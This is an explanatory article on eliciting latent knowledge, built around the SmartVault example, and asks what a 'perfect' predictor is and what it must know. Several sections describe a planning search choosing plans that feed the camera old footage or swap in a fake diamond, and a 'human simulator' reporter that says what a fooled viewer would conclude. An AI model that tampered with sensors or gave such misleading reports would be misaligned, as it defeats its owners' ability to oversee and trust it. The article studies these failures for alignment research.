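# Perfect Sensor Predictors in the Problem of Eliciting Latent Knowledge

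## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and what does the predictor do in it?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of how to train an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its trainers cannot check themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its usual form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on how to make AI systems act as people intend.

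In that form, the system is a *predictor*, a trained model that takes past sensor readings and a plan of action and outputs probabilities for future readings. The sensors are mostly cameras. Footage can look reassuring when something is badly wrong out of view, so people may not learn what they wanted to know even from a very accurate forecast of the footage.

A *latent variable* is a fact about the world that a particular observer cannot observe directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. In the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the relevant observers are the people questioning the AI system. The system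 may have instruments they lack, as Galle did, or it may draw better conclusions from the same data. The paper illustrates the second case with a drone that streams its laser range measurements to a human operator. The operator receives every point but cannot interpret them, while the AI system can estimate the size and distance of the objects ahead. The standard scenario is closer to this second case.

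### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond from thieves. Its many sensors and actuators can work together to stop even very sophisticated robberies. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so hands that job to an AI system.

The system uses the predictor to choose its actions. The predictor takes the video so far and one possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence. People judge whether the outcomes in predicted videos are good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then tries many action sequences (in the simplest version, all of them), and the vault carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

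This arrangement is attractive because people only have to look at the predicted result of an action sequence. They can follow some sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls the scenario a simplified caricature, but uses it because choosing plans by their predicted consequences may turn out to be a very effective way to use powerful AI. If so, someone will have a strong incentive to build such systems even where people can't understand the plans.

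The weakness is that people rate the video, even though they care about the diamond itself. Suppose a burglar is on the way and the search compares three plans. The first locks the door, but the burglar picks the lock, and the predicted video shows an empty pedestal. The second traps the burglar in the corridor, and the predicted video shows the diamond in its place. The third lets the burglar leave with the diamond but feeds the camera a picture of the room as it was before, so the predicted video again shows the diamond in its place.

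People reject the first plan and approve the other two. The procedure doesn't favour the second plan over the third. If the trap might fail, the procedure may even favour the third, because doctoring the picture is a more reliable way to show a diamond on screen than trying to stop a burglar. Replacing the diamond with a convincing fake would work equally well.

The predictor makes no error, even under the third plan, where it forecasts that the camera will show a diamond and the camera does. The argument also doesn't require the system to want to deceive its owner. The search looks for sequences that lead to highly rated videos, and some of those sequences fool the camera.

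### The reporter

The evaluators could avoid the third plan if they had a trustworthy answer to whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer were no, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. The question is also easy to understand because it concerns an object in a room, and answering it does not require settling what the AI system is trying to do or whether it is lying.

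The predictor may be able to supply the answer, because it is hard to see how a model could forecast the output of a doctored camera without taking the doctoring into account. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor working in two stages. It first infers what is happening, then turns the result into a predicted video. They propose training a second component, the *reporter*, which shares the first stage with the predictor and answers questions about the world in ordinary language. The combined model has to run in about the same time as the predictor alone and forecast about as well.

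Components with a similar function now exist. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes while producing its output.

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it questions and correct its answers, but people can only correct answers they can check. Christiano and colleagues therefore start with a strategy in which a weak AI operates the vault, so that people can understand everything that happens by examining the video and the actions. The AI may sometimes tamper with a sensor, but only in extremely obvious ways. People label these easy cases and train the reporter on the labels, hoping it will still answer honestly when a much stronger AI produces plans that nobody can follow.

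Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter has learned to do. Christiano and colleagues describe one possibility they want and one they fear, using a simple picture of how a predictor might reason.

### Bayes nets

A *Bayes net*, short for Bayesian network, is a diagram of what depends on what, with probabilities attached. Each node stands for something that can take different values. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a table of the probabilities of its values for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

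Charniak (1991) explains the idea in *Bayesian Networks without Tears* with the example of a man who comes home at night and wonders whether his family is out. He cannot see whether they are, but he can observe two things that depend on it. His wife often turns on an outdoor light when she leaves, and the family usually puts the dog in the back yard, where he may hear it bark. In this example, the family is out on 15 percent of evenings. The light is on 60 percent of the time when they are out and 5 percent of the time when they are at home, for instance because they expect a guest.

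If the man sees that the light is on, the probability that his family is out becomes

0.15 × 0.60 / (0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68.

If he also doesn't hear the dog, which he probably would have heard if it were in the yard, the probability drops to about 0.5. This is an example of *inference* in a Bayes net, which means fixing the nodes whose values are known and then computing the probabilities of all the others.

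An example from Darwiche's *Bayesian Networks* (2010) is closer to the vault. A fire alarm can go off because of a fire or because someone tampered with it. When the alarm sounds, both explanations become more likely. If someone then sees smoke, fire becomes more likely still and tampering becomes less likely, because the fire already accounts for the alarm. The network thus has separate nodes for the event the sensor is meant to detect and for tampering, and it computes how likely each one is even though nobody has observed either.

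Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor works in this way on a much larger scale. Its net has nodes for the actions and for both parts of the video, the first already recorded and the second still to be predicted. Many other nodes lie between these, and they may represent things as high-level as whether the diamond is in the room or as low-level as the voltage on a wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, infers a joint probability distribution over everything else, and outputs the resulting distribution over the second part of the video. If it forecasts a picture of a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering has to appear somewhere in the joint distribution.

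*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that no real neural network is this tidy. It defends the simplification by arguing that a good training method should not fail just because a predictor happens to reason with a Bayes net, and that a messier predictor is unlikely to make honest reporting any easier.

In this model, the person who labels the training cases also has a Bayes net, with nodes for familiar things such as robbers, cameras and diamonds. This person sees the action sequence and both parts of the video, infers the values of the remaining nodes, and answers a question by reading the values of the nodes it concerns.

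### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be the *direct translator*, which answers questions from what the predictor's own model represents as having happened. It converts the values of the predictor's nodes into values for the nodes of the human net. Suppose the human net has one node for the location of the diamond, with possible values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have a separate node for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and answers with the human description that fits its coordinates.

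The reporter they fear is the *human simulator*, which answers as a person would after seeing only the action plan and the predicted video. It takes both from the predictor, reasons from them as a human would, and reports the conclusion.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Write *z* for everything the predictor has inferred about a situation, *v* for the video, including its predicted part, and *a* for the action sequence. Asked a question *q*, the two reporters compute

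- direct translator: *T*(*q*, *z*), where *T* converts the predictor's nodes into the human nodes that *q* is about;
- human simulator: *H*(*q*, *v*, *a*), where *H* is the answer that a person would infer from the video and the actions.

The human simulator uses *z* only to obtain the predicted video, so anything else in *z*, such as the fact that the camera is showing a recording, has no effect on its answers. The direct translator uses all the relevant information in *z*, but its answers can still be false when the predictor itself is wrong about what happened.

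A case from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of an early 2022 contest for proposed solutions, shows when the two reporters give different answers. A robber steals the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a film of the room with the diamond still in it. If the screen goes up slowly, the camera records it and anyone who watches the video can tell that something is wrong, so this is an easy case. Suppose the robber repeats the theft, each time twice as fast. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video and the footage shows an undisturbed room, which makes this a hard case, although the theft is the same. The table gives each reporter's answer to the question "Is the diamond still in the room?", with a quiet night for comparison.

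| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes, and the diamond stays | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Theft behind a slow screen | A screen going up, then the diamond | No | No |
| Theft behind a screen raised between frames | The diamond throughout | No | Yes |

The direct translator gives the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts because almost nothing about the theft has changed, but the human simulator's answer reverses on the tenth because a human viewer would now be deceived.

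In the first two rows, a person can judge correctly, and both reporters give the same answer. People can confidently label only these kinds of cases, so training on their labels gives both reporters the same score. In the third row, the tampering is undetectable, and the reporters give different answers. If training has produced the human simulator, it will approve the plan that feeds the camera an old picture, and the search will be as likely to choose that plan as it would be without a reporter.

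*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) applies the two terms beyond the vault example, to language models. It contrasts a model that reports what it internally represents with one that reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

Christiano and colleagues assume throughout that the predictor forecasts well; later discussion often goes further and treats its forecasts as perfect, meaning roughly as good as its inputs allow. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up post of November 2022, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, starts from a diamond, some cameras and a machine learning system that is already "excellent at predicting what those cameras will see". It then asks how to distinguish cases where the system predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that someone will make the diamond appear to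 stay. The system can make the same correct forecast of what the cameras will see in both kinds of case. The task is to get the system to tell people which kind it has predicted.

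## In what sense is the predictor perfect?

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* never stipulates a perfect predictor. Christiano and colleagues write that the SmartVault's model can "accurately predict the final outcome" of a complicated sequence of actions, but they use "perfect" only for other things, such as a reporter's score in training or a set of labels without errors. They also allow for prediction errors. In one strategy they consider, a human operates the vault and tries to fool the humans watching, and they note that the operator may sometimes think of something that also fools the AI. Their formal statement of the problem starts from whatever model an optimisation algorithm finds by minimising some loss, and does not require the model to reach the lowest possible loss.

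The word "perfect" comes from later writers. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask what people could safely do with a predictive model if nobody had solved ELK. They begin with the same camera predictor and distinguish "a predictive model with perfect predictions" from a real one with limited capabilities.

"Perfect" could mean that the predictor is always certain and always right. It could mean that the predictor's probabilities are correct in situations like those in training, or that they are also correct for plans nobody has tried. Or it could mean that the system does as well as possible however the world changes.

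### Why perfect does not mean certain

A predictor that was always certain and right would give probability 1 to whatever the sensors later showed. This is possible only if the predictor's inputs determine every future reading, and in most situations they don't. Hubinger and colleagues give earthquakes as an example of something even a very advanced prediction model would probably fail to anticipate. A camera in the vault would record the shaking, but nothing in the earlier footage or the action plan would have indicated that it was coming.

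For Christiano and colleagues, a perfect predictor would be one with the right probabilities rather than one that is certain. In one of their examples, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49 percent. They also admit that no model could write out its probabilities for every possible video, since even a short one might have 2^1,000,000 possible versions. The usual way to define "the right probabilities" exactly is through the penalty used in training.

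### Log loss

*Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what the sensors showed. It is measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. A forecast of 1 for something that happens has a loss of 0, and a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. A forecast of 0 has an infinite loss, so a predictor that is certain and wrong even once has an infinite total loss. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), which discusses how to score forecasting tournaments, compares this penalty to that of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game.

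The same article points out that log loss gives the same total for several independent events whether one scores them separately or together. The frames of a video are not independent, but the loss on the whole video is still the sum of the losses on each frame if each forecast takes the earlier frames into account.

Suppose a sensor records whether the vault's outer door opens overnight. Given everything the predictor receives, the true probability that the door opens is 0.3. The table compares three forecasts.

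| Forecast that the door opens | Loss if it opens | Loss if it stays shut | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.010 | 1.389 |

The average in the first row is 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.7 × 0.357 ≈ 0.611, the lowest of any forecast. The predictor that gives 0.5 does better than the one that gives 0.3 on nights when the door opens, but worse on average.

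The remaining 0.611 nats come from the door and not from any fault in the forecast. To see this in general, write *q*(*y*) for the true probability of a reading *y*, given the inputs, and *p*(*y*) for the predictor's probability. The average loss is

−Σ *q*(*y*) log *p*(*y*) = −Σ *q*(*y*) log *q*(*y*) + Σ *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)).

The first term on the right is the *entropy* of the readings, a measure of how unpredictable they are given the inputs. The predictor's probabilities do not appear in it, so no forecast can reduce it. The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the forecast from the truth. Because log *x* is never greater than *x* − 1, the divergence is at least Σ *q*(*y*)(1 − *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)), which cannot be negative since *p* and *q* each sum to 1. The divergence is zero only when *p* and *q* are the same. In the example, the entropy is 0.611, and the forecast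 of 0.5 adds a divergence of 0.082.

A perfect predictor, then, is one with zero divergence. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a paper on forecasting theory, likewise calls the true distribution the "perfect" forecast and uses divergence to measure how far other forecasts are from it.

Log loss is one of a family of penalties, called strictly proper scoring rules, whose average is lowest only when the forecast matches the true probabilities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews this family. The same predictor is perfect under all of these rules, but the ranking of two imperfect predictors can depend on the rule, so "almost perfect" has no single meaning until a rule is chosen. Suppose a reading has a true probability of 1 percent, and one predictor gives it 0.01 percent while another gives it 5 percent. By squared error, the first predictor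 is better. By log loss, the second is better, with a divergence of about 0.025 nats against 0.036, because log loss heavily penalises a predictor for nearly ruling out something that does happen.

The right probabilities also depend on what the predictor receives. If the door opens only for deliveries, a predictor with access to the delivery schedule might reach a loss of zero. A predictor without the schedule can't do better than 0.611, but it is still perfect if it reaches that loss. An average loss of 0.611 could come from a perfect predictor with a hard question or a poor predictor with an easy one, so the loss alone doesn't show whether a predictor is perfect.

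Sometimes the inputs determine a sensor reading that no feasible computation could work out. Christiano and colleagues mention encrypted text, where even a very capable AI would find the inference prohibitively difficult. Suppose the first part of the video shows an encrypted message with only one possible decoding, and the second part will show that decoding on a screen. The true distribution gives the decoded text a probability near 1, but a real predictor would have to spread its probability over many texts. Assuming zero divergence therefore idealises the predictor's computing power as well as its training.

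In practice, training may not minimise log loss directly. Christiano and colleagues sketch a predictor that first uses the early video and the actions to guess a set of hidden numbers describing what will happen. Once it has the later video, it guesses the same numbers again. Training penalises the difference between the two guesses and any failure to reproduce the later video from the hidden numbers. In the standard version of this method, the combined penalty is on average at least as large as the log loss, so reducing the penalty lowers an upper limit on the log loss.

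If a predictor's outputs could influence the world, it might lower its loss by making the readings less varied, which reduces their entropy. This shouldn't count as better prediction. Hubinger and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the predictor is *myopic*, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and never shapes early outputs to make later predictions easier.

### Plans nobody has tried

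So far "average" has meant an average over the situations in the training data. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, a predictor that reaches the lowest possible average under a strictly proper scoring rule gives the right probabilities for all inputs except, at most, a set that has probability zero in the distribution that supplies the inputs. A plan that could never appear in training belongs to that exception, so the predictor could give any forecast for it and still reach the lowest possible average.

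Training also barely constrains the predictor's answers about rare plans. Suppose a kind of plan appears once in a million training cases, and the predictor gives a probability of 0.5 where the correct one is 0.3. The mistake adds less than a ten-millionth of a nat to the average loss. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that people can't safely do anything with a model if they know only that it was trained to predict, because it "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution", that is, on inputs unlike those in its training. To say anything further, they have to assume something about how the model works inside. They picture a Bayes net whose hidden states extend indefinitely into the future, so that the model can forecast camera images from later than any it has seen.

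In the SmartVault, the predictor's accuracy matters more for untried plans than for familiar ones, because the search is meant to find plans that people would not have thought of. If the predictor wrongly predicts that such a plan will leave a diamond on the screen, the plan ranks higher. Suppose the search covers ten million plans, none of which would leave a diamond on camera, and the predictor wrongly predicts a diamond for one in a million. The ten top-ranked plans are then the ten mistakes, even though the predictor is 99.9999 percent accurate over the whole set.

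Researchers who use learned predictors to control robots, usually in simulation, have run into the same problem. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that an optimiser keeps returning to action sequences that the model's errors make look better than they are, even if such errors are rare in the data. The paper adds that this does not depend on a particular optimiser, though not every optimised plan falls outside the range of the training data.

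Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. They trained a *world model*, which predicts an environment's next state from its current state and an action, on recordings of expert behaviour, then used it to plan routes to a goal. One planner started with a random action sequence and adjusted it step by step in the direction that brought the predicted final state closer to the goal. In a maze task, this planner found sequences that came close to the goal according to the model but not in the simulator, and the gap grew as the planning went on. A second planner, which sampled many candidate sequences and compared them, showed practically no gap. The damage from a predictor's errors therefore depends on the search method. The second planner's result is limited reassurance about the SmartVault, because in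 the simplest version its search tries every action sequence and so will find any error that makes a plan look better than it is.

A predictor's average error is also an unreliable guide to how well it will serve a search. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares many action sequences from the same starting positions, and separates the part of a model's error common to all the sequences from the part that differs between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the part that differed ranked the sequences better than correcting only the common part, although it left more error overall. This is what one would expect if a search depends more on knowing which plan is better than on predicting each plan's outcome accurately. But in a separate test where the chosen actions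 were carried out, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks.

In a footnote on untried plans, Christiano and colleagues say that a predictor of very sophisticated action sequences may need repeated rounds of training on increasingly sophisticated plans, instead of training only on a weak AI's actions. They don't discuss the complications of such a scheme, but they don't expect it to change their argument.

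Agrawal and colleagues tried something similar by letting the planner propose actions, running them in the simulator, and retraining the model with the true results added to its data. This failed to improve the step-by-step planner. The planner did improve when they trained the model on small changes to states and actions, chosen to make the model's errors as large as possible. It then matched or beat the sampling planner on six simulated tasks in about a tenth of the time. The failure shows that adding the planner's own plans to the data isn't always enough, though the scheme in the footnote might still work for a stronger predictor. Without a faithful simulator, the vault's owner would also have to carry out a dangerous plan to learn what the cameras show under it.

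The right probability is the chance that the sensors would show a given reading if the vault carried out the plan. For a plan nobody has tried, there is no past frequency to compare the forecast with. No training record can therefore establish that the predictor gives the right probabilities for every plan, and assuming that it does is much stronger than assuming a perfect training record.

Friedl and colleagues set an even broader requirement in their formal work. A "robustly capable" agent behaves optimally for its objective under every change in the distribution of situations, including changes that do not come from its own plans. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, and learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". If its answers are checked against another station's readings, an optimal system stops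 relying on the gauge and answers from the temperature and rainfall, or from how often the wind usually blows. It may still be wrong about the wind on a given day, so robust capability does not require certainty.

From here on, a *perfect predictor* is one that assigns the best possible probabilities to sensor readings, given its inputs, for every plan the search might consider, including untried ones. It may still be uncertain about the readings, but the search can't choose a plan because of a mistaken forecast. If the predictor gives a 90 percent chance that the camera will show a diamond, that is the correct probability given its inputs.

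## Why does accurate prediction suggest that the predictor knows what happened?

If a predictor perfectly forecasts what a camera will show, that suggests its computation also contains the information people want about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues argue that if tampering stops the camera from showing the room, the predictor could not forecast what the camera will show instead without "knowing" about the tampering.

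Suppose a burglar leaves with the diamond under each of two plans, which differ only in that the vault also feeds the camera an old picture of the diamond under the second. The camera will show an empty pedestal under the first plan and the diamond under the second, and an accurate predictor forecasts both correctly. Its computation must therefore differ between the plans, and the difference must depend on whether the old picture will reach the camera. If the vault is going to send the picture to the wrong input, the predictor has to forecast an empty pedestal under the second plan too.

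A single correct forecast is much weaker evidence than perfect accuracy that the predictor knows what happened. A predictor that missed both the theft and the doctoring would still predict an image of the diamond, because the camera shows one on most nights. A perfect predictor can't rely on what the camera usually shows, since it must also be right about the plans where the doctoring fails.

Christiano and colleagues make the same inference in a footnote about the strategy in which a human operator tries to fool an observer and then labels what happened. In their example, a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that there was no tampering. They argue that if the predictor correctly forecast normal-looking video, it must have identified the vulnerability the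 operator used. This is a problem for the strategy, because a reporter that reasons in human terms, but as well as the AI system can, would also find vulnerability 9, and the operator's labels would therefore not penalize it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has subtleties. One weakness is that "must" is too strong for a single night, when the predictor might have expected normal video anyway.

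### When does a model count as knowing?

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one until someone solves the problem. Instead, they list seven features that together would strongly suggest that a model gave one answer while knowing that another was better. They don't claim that knowledge requires all seven, and they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary situation. They accept that a case might have every feature and still not look like knowledge. For now, people have to judge such cases.

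In one of their examples, a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, and the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room. Christiano and colleagues think it very likely that the model understands that the diamond is gone. To see how their criteria apply, suppose a trapdoor in the pedestal drops the diamond down a chute while a mechanical arm lowers the fake into its place.

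The case easily meets the four criteria that concern the question and the model's grasp of it. The question is about something definite in the world, the location of the diamond, and this is not a borderline case. "Yes" and "no" are very different answers. The diamond's location has observable effects that people roughly understand. We may also suppose that the model understands the words well enough to answer correctly whenever people can check.

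The other three connect the fact to the training loss. The fact has to matter to the loss, meaning that the best output depends on it and that different outputs would have had very different losses if the fact had been different. It matters here because the camera will show one stone if the diamond falls but two if the trapdoor jams, since the fake will then land beside the diamond.

The model's computation must also contain a feature that is robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation must be what lowers the loss. Suppose some internal quantity is high when the diamond will fall and low when the trapdoor will jam, and the model uses it to predict whether there will be one stone or two. Scrambling this quantity would make the predictions worse. A quantity that tracks the time of night might also correlate with theft, if thieves tend to come late, but the model might use it only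 to predict how dark the picture will be. Its correlation with theft would then not lower the loss, so it would not be evidence that the model knew about the theft.

Finally, the output on this occasion has to score much better than it would have if the other answer had been right, and the same internal feature has to be the reason. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.99 to one stone and 0.005 to two. If the diamond falls as planned, the log loss is 0.01, but it would have been 5.3 if the trapdoor had jammed and the diamond had stayed. The forecast relied on the diamond leaving, so a reporter that says the diamond is still there contradicts information the model used.

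This last comparison depends on which alternative we imagine. If neither the arm nor the trapdoor had moved, the diamond would also still be in the room, but the camera would show one stone and the loss would be 0.01 again. Christiano and colleagues require only "some kind of counterfactual". The jammed trapdoor is a natural choice because it keeps the plan the same, but it works only because a jam would be visible. If no sensor reading, then or later, depended on whether the exchange had succeeded, the diamond's location would not affect the loss, and the criteria would give no reason to say that the model knew where the diamond was.

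### Which distinctions does perfect prediction require?

Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, gives a more exact account of what a predictor has to keep track of. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, treat two histories of observations *h* and *h*′ as equivalent if

P(future | *h*) = P(future | *h*′) for every possible future.

They call the resulting groups of histories *causal states*. They prove that the current causal state allows predictions as good as those from the whole history, and that any other summary that does this needs more memory. According to *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), the current causal state and the next observation together determine the next causal state, so a predictor can update its summary without going back over old recordings.

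A perfect predictor needs these distinctions to minimize log loss. Suppose two histories are equally common, and the vault's outer door will open with probability 0.1 after one and 0.5 after the other. A predictor that treats them alike must make the same forecast for both, and its best forecast is 0.3, with an average loss of 0.611 nats. A predictor that distinguishes them can reach 0.509. Merging the histories therefore raises the average loss by about 0.1 nats, so a perfect predictor can't merge them. But if the two histories give the same probabilities for the door and for every later reading, distinguishing them doesn't reduce the loss.

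A perfect predictor must therefore distinguish at least the causal states. Trained networks can learn this kind of information. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that a network trained to predict a process with three hidden states represented the probabilities of those states internally.

The theorem supports only part of the inference about tampering. If the doctored picture will run out at dawn, a history with the doctoring implies different readings from one without it, so a perfect predictor must tell them apart. But if trapping the burglar and doctoring the camera would produce the same sensor readings with the same probabilities, the theorem doesn't require the predictor to distinguish the two plans. The predictor may still do so, because working out what happens in the vault may be the only practical way to forecast the readings.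 The theorem doesn't establish this, because it covers only the information that the forecast needs and not how the predictor computes it.

A predictor may need to distinguish more histories when it has to predict the results of different planned actions. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes a version of the theory for processes with inputs as well as outputs, where the minimal optimal model is called an *ε-transducer*. There, two histories are equivalent only if they imply the same readings under every possible sequence of future actions. Suppose that restarting a doctored camera would restore the true picture. A history in which the camera was doctored is then not equivalent to one in which it wasn't, even if nobody ever restarts it, because a perfect predictor must be right about plans that include a restart.

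Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that observations are discrete and that the statistics of the process don't change over time. A vault that faces increasingly clever burglars would violate the second assumption, but the argument from log loss doesn't need it. Shalizi and Crutchfield also use "causal" in a very weak sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. *Causal blankets* (2020) warns that causal states are guaranteed to support conclusions about what would have happened otherwise only when the whole system is observed. Much of what happens in the vault is hidden, so causal states may be useful only for prediction there.

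### What must a system learn in order to adapt?

Changing something usually helps to show what causes what. If the camera picture and the diamond have always agreed, recordings alone may not show which depends on the other. If someone removes the diamond and the picture changes as a result, the picture depends on the diamond. An outside change like this is called an *intervention*. In a *causal* Bayes net, the arrows run from causes to effects, so the net also gives the right probabilities after interventions.

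*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system which keeps making good decisions after enough different interventions must have learned such a net, at least approximately. Richens and Everitt point out that the older good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) allows the controller's "model" to be trivial, so it shows much less than the claim it is known for, that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls.

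In their setting, an agent sees some variables, makes a decision and receives a *utility*, a numerical score. Its *regret* is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. They make three main assumptions:

- The decision does not change any environmental variable that affects the utility. Forecasts that nobody acts on satisfy this.
- No single way of deciding is best for every possible set of probabilities in the environment.
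- The agent has low regret after every *local intervention*, which changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, and after every random mixture of such interventions. These include changes to variables that the agent can't see.

The agent may know which intervention has occurred, but it gets no chance to retrain. If its regret is always zero, its decisions and the utility function are enough to reconstruct the causal Bayes net over all the variables that influence the utility, including the hidden ones. If its regret is at most δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except in cases such as when a variable's effects on expected utility cancel out exactly. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to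 find decisions with low regret.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent guesses whether the diamond is in the vault, scoring 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. An outsider wants to learn *p*, the probability that the diamond is there if someone leaves the door unlocked. The outsider tells the agent that someone has left the door unlocked, and the agent guesses that the diamond is there, so *p* must be at least a half.

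The outsider then describes a lottery. With probability *q*, someone leaves the door unlocked; otherwise, someone removes the diamond. The expected advantage of guessing "there" over "gone" is

*q*(2*p* − 1) − (1 − *q*),

which is zero when *q* = 1/(2*p*). If an optimal agent changes its guess at *q* = 0.625, then *p* is 0.8. The outsider can repeat the procedure with the door locked, and if the probability is different, the door affects the diamond. The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes. An agent with some regret may change its guess slightly too early or too late, which produces the errors in the reconstruction.

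A forecast scored by log loss can be a decision of this kind, and the diamond and the doctoring both influence the readings. A forecaster that remained optimal when someone moved the diamond, disabled a camera or changed any other hidden variable would therefore need to have learned how these variables affect one another. Good forecasts on ordinary recordings do not establish this. Correct forecasts for every plan the vault might carry out do not establish it either, because the vault's actions may not be able to change each hidden variable separately. The assumption is closer to the robust capability that Friedl and colleagues require.

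### What must a system learn in order to achieve many goals?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that pursues many different goals in one environment whose rules don't change. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of up to *n* steps to complete in order or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

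Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, one can compute an estimate whose error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimates for all states and actions together make up a *world model*, meaning a model that predicts the next state. For *P* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and an agent at least half as likely to succeed as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.092. Longer goals or a more successful agent lower this limit. When δ is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√*n* + 1/*n*.

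The bound is much less informative about rare events. With the same agent and *P* = 0.001, it allows an error of 0.0063, more than six times the probability. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still have learned almost nothing about a rare kind of tampering.

The proof again uses the point at which the agent changes its choice. The agent must return to one state and try the same action *n* times, and it can aim for either at most *r* successes or more than *r*. If the action succeeds with probability 0.3 and there are 100 trials, an optimal agent aims for more than *r* when *r* is below 30, and for at most *r* when *r* is 30 or higher. The switch occurs at the median number of successes, which gives the probability to within about 1/*n*. A less successful agent may switch somewhat earlier or later, so its choices give a less precise estimate of the probability.

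Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their first action. Such an agent can choose perfectly if it knows which action is most likely to work, even if it doesn't know how likely. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some of the longer goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered a model with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

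This theorem adds little for a system already assumed to forecast well, because it shows that the agent has a model that predicts the next state. It is more useful for systems that choose actions without a separate predictor that people could inspect. The agent also needs less causal knowledge under this theorem than under the theorem about interventions. If two variables change at the same moment, an agent can plan perfectly from their joint probabilities without knowing which one affects the other, but it may need to know this when someone intervenes on one of them.

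Neither theorem shows that a system contains an explicit model or uses one to plan. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) observes that both proofs recover the model by giving the agent different tasks or environments and observing its choices. The paper studies agents that receive no label identifying the task or environment and see only their own history, so anything they have learned about their current environment must be in their memory. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem supports no deeper claim about what an agent knows. They also leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables if it couldn't see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their theorem to partly hidden environments and to less general agents.

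### Could knowledge be nothing but prediction?

In these results, prediction is evidence of knowledge. Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, goes further and suggests that knowledge is just prediction. On this view, to know that one's keys are in one's pocket is to predict that one would feel them by reaching in. Ring's "predictive knowledge hypothesis" holds that all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions about one's own senses and actions. In a thought experiment, Ring builds twelve layers of such predictions, starting from pixels and touch sensors and ending with something like rooms and floor plans.

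On this view, a system can know some facts that no sensor ever registers, because its predictions cover what one *could* observe as well as what one will. "The stone is a fake" might mean that a jeweller who examined it would find glass. A system could predict this correctly even if no jeweller ever examined the stone.

But a predictor that receives only the vault's sensor readings, and considers only the vault's actions, may have no way to get the stone to a jeweller. If every available action would produce the same readings for the diamond and the fake, Ring's view implies that the predictor has nothing to know about which one is in the vault. The question is still meaningful for the owner, who can take the stone to a jeweller.

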